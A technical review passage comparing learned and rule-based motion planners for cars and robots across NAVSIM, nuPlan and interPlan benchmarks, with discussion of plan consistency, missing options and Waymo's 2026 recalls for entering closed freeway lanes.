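*Code WAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a different measure of consistency, Extended Comfort, which comes closer to what a passenger would feel. It is part of NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates a car following a planned trajectory for four seconds in a recorded scene. NAVSIM simulates two successive plans and compares the resulting motions over the time they share. The pair passes only if the typical (root-mean-square) differences stay within four limits: 0.7 m/s² for acceleration, 0.5 m/s³ for jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), 0.1 rad/s for turning rate, and 0.1 rad/s² for the rate of change of turning rate.

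The test needs no reference path, but its limits assume that the plan should not change much. A proper emergency stop would fail it.

DrivoR, an existing planner, proposes 64 trajectories per scene. Chen and colleagues varied how many of these it could choose from, without retraining it. The overall score in the table below combines safety, compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort on a scale from 0 to 100.

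| Candidates available | Overall score | Consistent pairs | Overall score with motion check | Consistent pairs with motion check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.99 | 45.2% | 39.99 | 45.2% |
| 4 | 44.56 | 43.5% | 45.04 | 47.9% |
| 16 | 54.19 | 42.8% | 56.34 | 54.1% |
| 64 | 54.56 | 40.2% | 56.70 | 57.8% |

With more candidates, the planner chose better individual plans, but successive plans agreed less often. This is probably because a larger set contains more near-ties, so small changes in the learned scores change the winner more often. In several illustrated scenes, 20 to 30 of the 34 candidates were compatible with the previous plan, but the one with the highest learned score was not. Chen and colleagues selected those scenes, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is.

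The motion check in the last two columns is the main idea of CodeWAM, the team's planner. A short program uses the car's current speed, acceleration and rate of turn to compute how the car would actually move if it adopted a candidate. A car that is turning left has to stop doing so before it can follow a candidate to the right, and the simulated motion includes that delay. The planner then favors candidates whose motion fits both the previous plan and the car's recent movement.

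The check raised the share of consistent pairs from 40.2% to 57.8%, but some improvement was almost certain because the check selects candidates by the same criterion the test applies. The previous plan in each pair also came from the original selection method, whereas a car using the check would use it for both plans.

The 2.14-point gain in the overall score may not mean safer driving. Extended Comfort has a weight of 2 out of 16 in the averaged part of the score, so if the official comfort figure rose by the same 17.6 percentage points as the consistent pairs, this alone could add about 2.2 points to a plan's score. The check also helps planners other than CodeWAM, as it raised the score of Hydra-MDP, another planner that picks from a list, from 41.16 to 43.35.

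Some published scores show that a steadier planner does not always drive better. The NAVSIM version of MomADv2 builds on an older planner called TransFuser. On ordinary NAVSIM scenes, MomADv2 scores higher than TransFuser on Extended Comfort, which reflects steadiness (91.7 against 87.2). On navhard, a set of difficult scenes, it scores much lower in the first part of the test (51.0 against 79.1). Yet MomADv2 stays on the drivable area in 92.7% of those scenes, compared with 79.5% for TransFuser, and its overall score is higher, at 39.5 against 23.1.

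### Switching sides until the robot collides

The planners above produced plans for recorded scenes, so an inconsistent choice rarely had consequences. *SanD-Planner* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) provides closed-loop evidence that switching sides can cause a collision. Its planner steers a small mobile robot, which is slower than a car and can turn in less space, but must likewise choose which side of a pillar to pass.

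SanD-Planner is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a path in several steps. In each cycle it generates a set of candidate paths from depth images. A hand-written cost function then scores each path by adding up how far it intrudes on the safety distance around obstacles, how long it is, and how far from the goal it ends. The robot follows the path with the lowest cost until the next cycle, about a tenth of a second later.

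When a robot faces a symmetrical pillar, the paths around the left and right have almost the same cost. One version of the planner started each cycle without any information about its last choice. The lowest-cost path then alternated between the two sides and the robot's heading swung back and forth, even though each path was reasonable when the planner chose it. In the example that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the robot ran into the pillar.

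The remedy was to tell the network which way the previous path had set off. This concentrated the candidates on one side, and more trips succeeded:

| Simulated scene | Success without previous heading | Success with previous heading |
|---|---|---|
| Scene 1 | 79% | 87% |
| Scene 2 | 93% | 99% |
| Average | 86% | 93% |

The average failure rate fell from 14% to 7%. These figures cover all failures, so we don't know how many of the avoided ones involved switching. Wang and colleagues say only that collisions without the heading often happened near symmetrical obstacles.

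This is nevertheless the clearest case of overreaction among the tests of learned planners, because the correct response is known. The pillar does not move and either side is acceptable, so the robot should keep to one side. TPC averages over thousands of samples, so the same alternation would add only a few centimetres to the result.

The remedy could make the network rely less on the images. During training, the heading comes from the expert path that the network has to reproduce, so the network could learn to copy the heading, much as imitation planners learn to repeat their previous action. A robot that did this would hold its course too long when someone stepped in front of it. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the planner among pedestrians on a four-legged robot, but they reported the comparison with and without the heading only for simulated obstacle courses.

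Wang and colleagues also reduced another kind of overreaction, in which uncertainty about something far away changes what the robot does now. Depth cameras are unreliable at long range, so the far end of a plan often shifts for no good reason. SanD-Planner describes its path with eight control points that pull a smooth curve, called a B-spline, towards them. Each stretch of the curve depends on only four neighbouring points. If an error moves some of the control points, no part of the curve moves further than the point with the largest error:

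$$\max_u \lVert \tau'(u)-\tau(u)\rVert \le \max_i \lVert \Delta Q_i\rVert$$

Here *τ* and *τ′* are the curve before and after the error, *u* is the position along the curve, and Δ*Q* is the displacement of a control point. When the team randomly shifted the last four points by up to a metre, the first 1.5 metres of the path hardly changed. A common alternative, a cubic spline that passes through all eight points, wavered along its whole length.

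In closed-loop simulation, the B-spline version succeeded in 93.0% of trips on the obstacle courses and the cubic spline version in 75.0%. Indoors, the figures were 83.5% and 72.0%. The way a network represents its path can therefore affect its robustness as much as the memory of its last plan.

### Edits that the planner cannot see

Measures of consistency can't reveal missed reactions, because a planner that doesn't detect a change keeps its plan steady. To find this fault, a tester has to add something to the scene that requires a response.

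Carnegie Mellon University's *Problem Statement*, from a student project on a learned planner called RAP, gives two reasons to expect RAP to fail to react when it should. First, RAP uses a simplified drawing of the scene that shows the shape of the road and the positions of other road users, but cannot show traffic signs, including stop signs, speed limits and school zones. Second, pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk and unguarded obstacles on the road appear in fewer than 0.01% of RAP's training samples.

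The students ask whether RAP can react to signs at all. If a tester adds a stop sign, the drawing doesn't change, so a network that plans from the drawing alone must produce the same plan. Better training or a better reward can't change this. RAP could respond to the sign only if another input provided information about it.

The problem with the rare pedestrians is missing data. Fewer than 100 in a million training samples would contain one of these situations. A network that got all of them wrong could still be right in more than 99.99% of samples, and its average training error would hardly show the fault.

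Stop signs and pedestrians are good subjects for edited scenes because the proper response is fairly clear. The car should stop at a stop sign and should slow down or stop for a pedestrian in its path. But the result of a single edit can be misleading, since a planner that brakes for every unfamiliar object would also stop at the sign. Similarly, RAP might correctly ignore a sign that faces a side road only because it can't detect the sign.

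To distinguish these cases, the tester makes two separate edits to the scene. One adds a stop sign that applies to the car, and the other adds one that applies only to traffic from a side road.

| Planner | Sign applies to the car | Sign applies to the side road |
|---|---|---|
| Blind to signs | drives on (wrong) | drives on (right) |
| Brakes for every sign | stops (right) | stops (wrong) |
| Understands signs | stops (right) | drives on (right) |

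An open-loop version of this test shows whether the plan changes, and a closed-loop version also shows whether the car stops before the line. The students planned to analyse RAP's recorded behaviour and to run closed-loop simulations of rare situations with a tool called InterPlan.

A comparison in the SanD-Planner study suggests that planners can also miss objects that their sensors do detect. The robot planner ViPlanner uses depth images and labels for the type of each object or surface, while iPlanner uses only depth images. ViPlanner succeeded more often than iPlanner in realistic indoor scenes (54.3% against 48.8%), but much less often on courses made of simple geometric shapes (72.4% against 84.8%).

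Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shapes, which fit no clear category. If they are right, the labels helped with familiar objects but caused errors with unfamiliar ones, even though the depth images showed where the obstacles were. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the two planners also differ in their training and no test changed only the labels. For a car, the equivalent would be a mattress or a fallen load on the road.

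### Planning from a slightly different position

Another kind of edit moves the car but keeps the road and the traffic the same. Navhard, the difficult part of NAVSIM, does this in two stages. The planner first receives real images from a recorded drive and plans the next four seconds. It then receives artificial images that show the scene from positions near the end of that plan, and plans again.

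Positions close to where the plan ended count most. A position half a metre away has 29% of the weight of one at the endpoint, and a position a metre away has less than 1%. The test falls between open-loop and closed-loop, because the first plan affects which of the prepared images count, but the planner never drives from one stage to the next. A plan scores well if it avoids collisions, stays on the road and obeys the rules, so there is no single correct path.

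The table gives the scores that Chen and colleagues and the ActWorld-JEPA team report for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault and for staying on the drivable area.

| Planner | Avoiding collisions, real images | Avoiding collisions, shifted position | Staying on the road, real images | Staying on the road, shifted position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 96.2 | 77.7 | 79.5 | 70.2 |
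| RAP-DINO, a version of RAP | 97.1 | 83.2 | 94.4 | 83.9 |
| MomADv2 | 97.7 | 85.9 | 92.7 | 87.0 |
| ActWorld-JEPA | 95.8 | 86.7 | 96.4 | 86.3 |
| CodeWAM | 95.6 | 89.9 | 96.4 | 88.1 |
| SpanVLA | 98.4 | 86.9 | 94.3 | 84.3 |
| DiffVLA | 95.7 | 81.2 | 99.2 | 88.8 |

Every planner did worse from the shifted positions. SpanVLA and DiffVLA are vision-language-action models, which combine image processing with a language model and output a driving trajectory. Their collision scores fell by 11.5 and 14.5 points. The other planners lost between 5.7 and 18.5 points, so including a language model did not clearly reduce the drop.

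The change of position is probably not the only cause. The second stage also takes place later in the scene, when the situation may be harder, and it uses artificial images. In the first stage, the benchmark does not penalize some violations if the human driver committed them too, but it does penalize them in the second. A fairer test would also give each planner artificial images from the original position. The difference in scores between the two artificial versions would then show the effect of moving the car.

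CodeWAM's collision score fell least, possibly because of its training. Chen and colleagues trained the part that evaluates candidates on shifted positions, artificial images and, as in DAgger, situations the planner itself had reached. But CodeWAM also differs from the others in its network and selection method, and MomADv2's score for staying on the road fell less than CodeWAM's. The comparison is consistent with the idea that training on unfamiliar positions helps, but doesn't prove it.

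### Training against disturbances

Developers can also disturb a planner's input during training so that it learns to cope with errors, but too strong a disturbance can harm ordinary driving. Song and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to MomAD's internal description of objects and lanes during training, then testing each version on undisturbed recordings.

| Noise level in training | TPC | Predicted collisions |
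|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 m | 0.11% |
| 0.05 | 0.54 m | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 0.54 m | 0.09% |
| 0.2 | 0.58 m | 0.18% |
| 0.3 | 0.61 m | 0.22% |

Adding a little noise during training made almost no difference, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 more than doubled the collision rate. The test was open-loop, and the only reference for the proper response was the human driver's trajectory. Because the team did not add noise in the test, the results show how much this training worsened performance on ordinary scenes but not how much it improved robustness.

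SanD-Planner's training included more realistic disturbances. The program froze or repeated depth images with a probability of 10% to imitate delays. It also removed pixels and added an error that grew with the square of the distance. The robot later navigated real corridors, offices and outdoor paths without further training. Wang and colleagues did not report a version trained without the disturbances, so it is unclear how much the disturbances contributed to this result.

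Random disturbances are also much milder than deliberate ones. The drone planners that Vemprala and Kapoor tested coped well with a second robot that moved at random, but mostly failed against a hostile one. Those planners were optimisers, but a network that has learned to tolerate random noise may also fail when another road user happens to be in the worst possible place.

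## Benchmarks that put rule-based and learned planners through the same scenes

Most of the tests described so far examined one kind of planner at a time, but benchmarks can compare both kinds more directly. On nuPlan, the main public benchmark for closed-loop planning, a fairly simple rule-based planner called PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 in 2023, beating every learned planner tested. A year later, researchers added obstacles and new destinations to nuPlan scenes, and PDM-Closed's score fell to 42. PDM-Closed picks the best of 15 options, and in many of the new scenes the best path was not among them. Kinked paths and local minima do not explain most of the drop.

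### How nuPlan scores a drive

nuPlan takes its scenes from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A simulated scene lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives a detailed map and the positions of other road users, so camera and lidar errors play almost no part. A controller converts the planned trajectory into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model then moves the car.

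With the weights given earlier, the closed-loop score for one scene is

$$S = 100 \times \prod_i m_i \times \frac{5T + 5P + 4V + 2K}{16}$$

*T* stands for keeping clear of imminent collisions, *P* for progress compared with the human driver, *V* for respecting the speed limit and *K* for comfort. Each is between 0 and 1. Each multiplier *m* stands for a serious failure and is 1 if the car avoids it.

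A planner scores 94 if it covers 80% of the human driver's distance and is otherwise perfect, but it can score 0 if it hits a vehicle, even if it covers the full distance. The scoring therefore penalizes rash driving far more than needless caution, so a high average is weak evidence that a planner usually took the best path.

Researchers usually report results on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes of 14 types. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) objects that these are mostly basic driving situations.

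### How PDM-Closed won in 2023

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built PDM-Closed around the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. For a car at speed *v* with a gap *s* to whatever is in front, IDM computes the acceleration

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

where *a* is the acceleration limit, *v*₀ the target speed, *s\** the safety margin and *δ* a fixed exponent. A car using IDM alone stays on the lane's centre line. Behind a parked vehicle, it comes to rest when *s* equals *s\**, because the expression is then zero, and it stays there.

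PDM-Closed uses this formula to produce several options and then compares them:

1. It searches the map for the lanes that lead to the destination and extracts their centre line.
2. It predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 trajectories, using five target speeds (20% to 100% of the speed limit) on each of three lines: the centre line and the lines 1 metre to its left and right.
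4. It simulates how the car would follow each trajectory over four seconds.
5. It scores the results for safety, progress and comfort and chooses the highest. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

The table compares this planner with others on Val14. The closed-loop scores are for reactive traffic.

| Planner | Type | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score |
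|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanDriver | learned | 50 | 82 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 54 | 86 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 72 | 64 |
| IDM | rule-based | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 92 | 42 |

The two columns rank the planners in nearly opposite order. PDM-Open, a small network from the same team, came first in the open-loop test although it ignores all other road users. Its only inputs are the lane's centre line and the car's own recent motion, which are enough to predict roughly where a human driver will be but not to drive the car.

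The team won that year's nuPlan challenge against 24 others with a hybrid called PDM-Hybrid, in which a network adjusts PDM-Closed's trajectory. The network changes only the part more than two seconds ahead, and nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds. The network therefore raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without affecting how the car drove.

PDM-Closed also had two advantages that would not carry over to a real road. Its scoring closely resembles the benchmark's, and it tests its options with the benchmark's own controller and vehicle model. A learned planner must work with that controller without having been trained on it. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) found that a more accurate controller alone raised their learned planner's Val14 score from 78.4 to 82.5.

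The 2023 ranking no longer holds. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that GIGAFLOW, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, scores 93.8 on Val14 with reactive traffic, against 92.1 for PDM-Closed. Among the planners it compares, the best one trained purely on human driving scores 85.4.

### Eighty altered scenes

PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 on the benchmark even though it cannot change lanes. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* that the benchmark was too easy, and built a harder one, interPlan.

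They first looked for hard scenes in Val14 by collecting the 51 in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Simulation faults caused 20 of the low scores, for example when the car started off the road or an object suddenly appeared in front of it. In another 8 scenes, simulated traffic behaved unrealistically, for example by running a red light. Basic planner errors caused 13 more, and the other 10 involved collisions with pedestrians or during merges, some of which the simulation partly caused. None of the 51 scenes required the car to negotiate a lane change.

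The team therefore altered nuPlan scenes by hand or with simple rules. interPlan has ten scenes of each of eight types:

- cones close off part of the road for construction
- crashed vehicles block the way
- pedestrians step into the road as the car approaches, for example at a bus stop
- a parked vehicle sticks out into the lane, and the car can edge past it
- a parked vehicle blocks the lane, and the car has to use the oncoming lane
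- a new destination requires lane changes, in light, medium or dense traffic (three types)

In the lane-change scenes, some drivers brake as soon as the car begins to enter their lane, and others wait until it is fully in. The score also depends on how many of the required lane changes the car completed. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores 0. The planners had no training on the altered scenes.

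| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan | Edging past a parked vehicle | Goal lane reached | Lane-change scenes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanDriver | learned | 50 | 4 | 0 | 30% | 47% |
| GameFormer | learned | 75 | 11 | 0 | 30% | 87% |
| DTPP | learned | 73 | 25 | 10 | 33% | 93% |
| PDM-Open | learned | 54 | 25 | 36 | 40% | 43% |
| IDM | rule-based | 77 | 31 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
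| IDM with MOBIL | rule-based | 75 | 31 | 0 | 52% | 80% |
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 92 | 42 | 74 | 0% | 100% |

Every planner's score fell by more than half, but the two types failed for different reasons. In the lane-change scenes, UrbanDriver, GameFormer and PDM-Open often hit something or left the road, while IDM and PDM-Closed stayed safely in the wrong lane. The experiment does not support the common expectation that learned planners cope better with unfamiliar situations.

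Some of the points are misleading. PDM-Open passed a parked car in one overtaking scene only because it failed to follow a bend. In the lane-change scenes, PDM-Closed scored 62 even though it never tried to change lanes and so never reached the goal lane. With MOBIL, an added rule for deciding when a lane change is safe, IDM reached the goal lane in about half of these scenes but averaged only 54 because it sometimes collided or left the road.

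PDM-Closed has more options than IDM but scored lower in scenes with pedestrians, 48 against 66. Hallgarten and colleagues attribute this to its planning horizon of two seconds. In two scenes, the pedestrian came within that horizon too late for the car to avoid a collision. In another, PDM-Closed swerved around the pedestrians at speed instead of stopping.

### The best path was not among the options

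In interPlan's ten nudging scenes, where a parked vehicle sticks out into the lane, IDM stops behind the vehicle every time and scores 0. PDM-Closed also considers lines 1 metre to either side, and scores 74. These scenes account for 9.25 points of its 10.75-point lead over IDM on the whole benchmark. The sideways options make little difference on Val14, where PDM-Closed's score fell only from 92 to 89 when Dauner and colleagues removed them.

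The same limitation explains why PDM-Closed never reached a goal lane. All 15 trajectories it compares follow its current lane, so it cannot choose a lane change even when one would be better.

This is a third cause of non-optimal decisions, besides kinked paths and local minima. If Π is the set of options that a planner compares and *C* is the cost of a path, the planner's loss is

$$L = \min_{\pi \in \Pi} C(\pi) - \min_{\text{all } \pi} C(\pi)$$

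PDM-Closed checks every option in Π, so it always finds the first minimum exactly. Its paths are smooth, and it cannot get stuck partway through a search. The loss comes entirely from options missing from Π, so extra computing time can reduce it only if the planner uses that time to generate more options. The lattice planner that could not get past a barrel had the same problem with its stored motions.

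A small set of options can also make a planner's decisions less robust. In the earlier example with one obstacle, the car's centre must stay at least 2 metres from the obstacle's centre. If the obstacle is 1 metre to the left of the car's line, a shift of 1 metre to the right is just enough. If it is 0.99 metres to the left, the best path shifts 1.01 metres, and its cost rises by only about 2%. A planner that can only shift by 1 metre or stay on its line would pass the obstacle in the first scene but stop behind it in the second.

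### Adding the missing options

If missing options are the main problem, adding them should raise the score without any better understanding of traffic. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with RAD, which extends PDM-Closed in several ways:

- It searches for routes again at every step. PDM-Closed does so only at the start, and never updates them if something blocks the way.
- It adds the centre lines of neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones.
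- It adds a set of typical trajectories extracted from human driving, such as swerves around obstacles.
- It rewards ending up closer to the destination.
- When the way is blocked, it reduces the penalties for leaving the drivable area or driving in the oncoming direction.

On interPlan, RAD scored 72 and PDM-Closed scored 42. LAD, the team's learned planner, scored 40. It combines a scene-encoding network with a small language model and selects one trajectory from a fixed list. RAD-LAD, which adds LAD's trajectory and variations on it to RAD's options, scored 74.

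Most of the improvement therefore came from rules. The two extra points from the language model amount to less than two of the 80 scenes, too little to show that it helps. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that much of what such benchmarks count as difficult is geometry, which a planner can handle once it can change lanes.

Some of RAD's gain comes from its last two changes, which alter how it scores its options rather than adding more. On a separate set of interPlan scenes, they raised RAD's benchmark score from 84 to 93. RAD's features also closely match the kinds of scene in interPlan, so its result is weaker evidence about situations that no designer foresaw.

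An experiment with LAD shows how much a planner's inputs can matter. PlanTF, the network LAD builds on, did not originally take in static objects such as barriers and cones. Adding them to its input raised its score on a set of difficult nuPlan scenes from 59.7 to 68.5, while all the training with language added less than 2 points.

Mosaic, published a month after RAD-LAD, combines two complete planners. At every step, PDM-Closed and a partly learned planner called FlowDrive\* each propose a trajectory. A shared check rejects any trajectory that would cause a collision within two seconds, and a scoring rule picks the better of those that remain. If neither passes, the car makes an emergency stop.

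| Planner | Val14, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| FlowDrive\* | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | 94.2 | 54.1 |

Without retraining, Mosaic scored 10 points higher on interPlan than either of its two planners alone, which suggests that each finds good paths that the other misses. It remains far below RAD's 72, since it can only choose from what those planners propose. On Val14, Mosaic had 16 at-fault collisions, compared with 25 for each planner alone. Harder emergency braking, at 8 m/s² instead of 4.05, may explain some of this reduction.

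Having more options can also make a planner switch repeatedly between them. Hallgarten and colleagues tested a hybrid in which a language model picks a manoeuvre once a second, such as merging left or overtaking, and PDM-Closed works out the trajectory. It scored 53 on interPlan with the best of three language models, but it often switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting for oncoming traffic, and ended up stuck behind the obstacle. Mosaic's scoring rule has no term for keeping to the previous plan either, so Mosaic could alternate between its two planners when their proposals are almost equally good.

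### Who drives the other cars

In nuPlan's reactive setting, IDM also controls the surrounding vehicles. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that this may unfairly favour IDM-based planners. Dauner and colleagues add that these vehicles keep strictly to the lane's centre and are unrealistically passive.

*nuPlan-R* tests how much this matters by replacing IDM with a network trained on recorded traffic. The network controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the car, and the rest repeat their recorded movements. The table gives closed-loop scores on a random set of scenes and on Test14-Hard, a set of difficult scenes.

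| Planner | Random scenes, IDM traffic | Random scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, IDM traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Replay of the human's drive | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

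With learned traffic, the rule-based planners lose points and most of the learned ones gain. On the hard scenes, PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner swap places. The last row is a reason to doubt the team's claim that its benchmark is fairer. The replay repeats what the human driver did and reacts to nothing, yet it gains 17 to 18 points. The learned traffic apparently behaves much as the real traffic did, which favours any planner that drives roughly as the human did. Planners that imitate human drivers may benefit from the new traffic, just as planners related to IDM benefited from the old traffic.

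The choice of hard scenes also puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage. As *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* points out, Test14-Hard consists of the 20 scenes of each type on which PDM-Closed did worst. If two planners each fail in 10% of scenes, independently of each other, then in a test made up only of the first planner's failures, the first fails every time and the second fails in 10% of scenes. On the random scenes, PDM-Closed outscores Diffusion Planner by 90.6 to 88.5, even with learned traffic.

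The traffic setting can also distort comparisons with human driving. Ghosh and colleagues report that RAD halves the gap between PDM-Closed and a human on Test14-Hard, from 10.8 points to 5.4. They use a human score of 86.0, but *nuPlan-R* reports 68.8 for the human's drive in IDM traffic. The higher score probably comes from the non-reactive setting, in which case the gap is between scores from two different tests. RAD's lead over PDM-Closed does not depend on the human score.

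### What a score on interPlan can show

Each type has ten scenes, so a single scene can change a type's score by 10 points. PDM-Closed's score of 9 for overtaking comes from one scene, the only one without oncoming traffic. The overall score is more reliable. A difference of 30 points, as between PDM-Closed and RAD, is too large to depend on a few scenes, but a difference of 2 or 3 points means little.

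Researchers still use interPlan, but not always the same version. *GRID-Planner* (October 2026) reports results on both interPlan and nuPlan. *G2DP* (2026) uses a version with 335 scenes, so its scores may not be comparable with those from the original 80. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) builds another set with interPlan's tools and reports its results separately.

A more basic limitation is that interPlan mostly tests whether a planner changes its plan when it should, because most of the benchmark's changes block the old path or make it lead to the wrong place. In tests by Le Large and colleagues, recorded human drives scored 80.3 on Val14 but only 14.8 on interPlan, because the humans had driven without the added obstacles and destinations. The cone tests on Apollo check whether a planner keeps its path when it should, and a planner could do well on one and badly on the other. PDM-Closed,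 for example, always stays in its lane, so it would avoid Apollo's needless detour through the next lane but could not make a necessary one.

### Whether success in a hard case carries over to easier ones

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, came closer to testing steadiness, with a method that compares a system's decisions across related scenes. The car has to join or cross a road on which another vehicle has priority. That vehicle approaches at the speed limit *v*ₗ from a distance *x*ₐ, and a third vehicle stands still at a distance *x*_f beyond the point where the paths meet. The car can go first only if

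$$t \le \frac{x_a}{v_l} \quad \text{and} \quad B \le x_f$$

where *t* is the time it needs to reach the meeting point, and *B* is the distance it then needs to stop. Increasing either distance leaves every safe manoeuvre safe and may add new ones. A system that goes safely when the gaps are small should therefore also manage when they are larger.

The team tested eight complete driving systems in simulation. Four were modular (Apollo, Autoware and the built-in autopilots of the CARLA and LGSVL simulators), and four were end-to-end networks. The two middle columns show how often a system misjudged a gap near the limit and went when it should have waited. The last column shows a more serious inconsistency, where a system failed an easier case after passing a harder one.

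| System | Design | Misjudged gap, merging | Misjudged gap, crossing at yield signs | Failed an easier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | modular | 0.8% | 55.4% | 3.9% (lane changes) |
| Autoware | modular | 18.0% | 61.2% | none |
| CARLA autopilot | modular | 9.0% | 47.5% | none |
| LGSVL autopilot | modular | 31.5% | 58.1% | none |
| InterFuser | end-to-end | 5.1% | 65.5% | 1.7% (merging), 3.8% (lane changes) |
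| MILE | end-to-end | 9.5% | 60.3% | 7.3% (traffic lights) |
| TransFuser | end-to-end | 6.8% | 71.5% | 4.2% (merging) |
| LMDrive | end-to-end | 2.5% | unsafe from both starting states | 4.9% (merging) |

All four end-to-end systems failed cases that were easier than ones they had passed, compared with one of the four modular systems. This is some evidence that learned systems decide less consistently, but the planner may not be at fault, because complete systems can also make perception errors. The comparison also makes systems that always fail look consistent. Autoware did not complete a lane change from any of its four starting states, however large the gaps were, so none of its lane-change failures could count as inconsistent.

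Apollo also made safe but non-optimal decisions. In 12.7% of the merging tests, it waited when it could have gone safely. The path comparison in *Decictor* would not have detected these decisions.

For cases of exactly equal difficulty, Li and colleagues give examples instead of rates. In earlier work, they found that a system could pass a test and then fail it after they rotated all the vehicles to another part of the map, keeping the distances and speeds the same. In the newer study, LMDrive merged safely in front of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point. When the team added a second vehicle behind it, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass. The second vehicle did not affect whether LMDrive could go first, so this decision flip is much like Apollo's.

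Decisions also depended on how the car had reached its current state. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when a test began at 27.5 m/s than when it slowed through that speed while braking from 30 m/s. For Autoware the difference was 22 metres. At 27.5 m/s a car covers 26 metres in just under a second, so a delay before the brakes take effect could explain much of the difference.

The CARLA autopilot showed the same dependence when accelerating. It crossed a junction safely from one starting state. When the test was restarted from a later state in that run, it accelerated less and hit the approaching vehicle. Seven of the eight systems were inconsistent in this way when braking, and all eight when accelerating.

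Some of a planner's dependence on the past is deliberate, as with hysteresis. But benchmark scenes start the planner without its earlier plans, so it may behave differently than it would if it reached the same situation partway through a trip.

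## What cars on public roads and their recall records show

On 9 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. Three days earlier, Waymo had updated its software to make this less likely. Public records of such wrong decisions seldom identify which part of the system was at fault.

### What a recall report contains

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect, including a software flaw, must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the report. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it can carry out a software recall by updating their software or restricting where they drive.

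A recall report gives the manufacturer's account of how many vehicles have the defect, what went wrong and what the remedy is. It usually leaves out what the sensors detected, which paths the planner compared, and how often other cars handled the same scene correctly.

Recall reports also leave out most of the decisions that *Decictor* looked for. A needless detour around two cones is not a safety defect, so no manufacturer has to report it. The public mostly hears of such cases by chance. In May 2021, a passenger, Joel Johnson, filmed a driverless Waymo van in Chandler, Arizona, that got stuck at cones closing a lane, blocked traffic, and drove off when Waymo's staff came to help. Waymo said its remote staff had given the van incorrect guidance. Outsiders could not confirm this without the van's logs, so they can't tell from the video whether the planner would have found a way past the cones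 by itself.

### From the June recall to the freeway ban

Waymo filed two recalls because its cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026. The first covers 13 entries in April and May, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists by date. The second covers 11 more in October and November.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|
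| 11 and 19 April | 6 | drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | restricted freeway driving, then improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7 | drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | entered closed freeway lanes | updated the software on 6 November |
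| 9 November | 3 | entered lanes closed with cones | stopped all freeway driving and filed a second recall |

In its original June filing, Waymo promised only improvements that it had yet to deploy. It described them in the 2 July version. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones in advance and to let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. It began updating the cars on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

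The entries resumed by 1 October, 14 weeks after the cars began to return to the freeways. The three entries on 9 November came after Waymo's 6 November update, which was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

The June update did not solve the problem, and it is hard to tell how much it helped because the reports don't give the distance driven. They list 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, so the daily rates are similar. But Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the first period and had a larger fleet in the second. If the cars drove three times as far on freeways in the second period, the rate per kilometre fell by more than 70%.

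On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV described the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban became public on 17 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order applied only to California. The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

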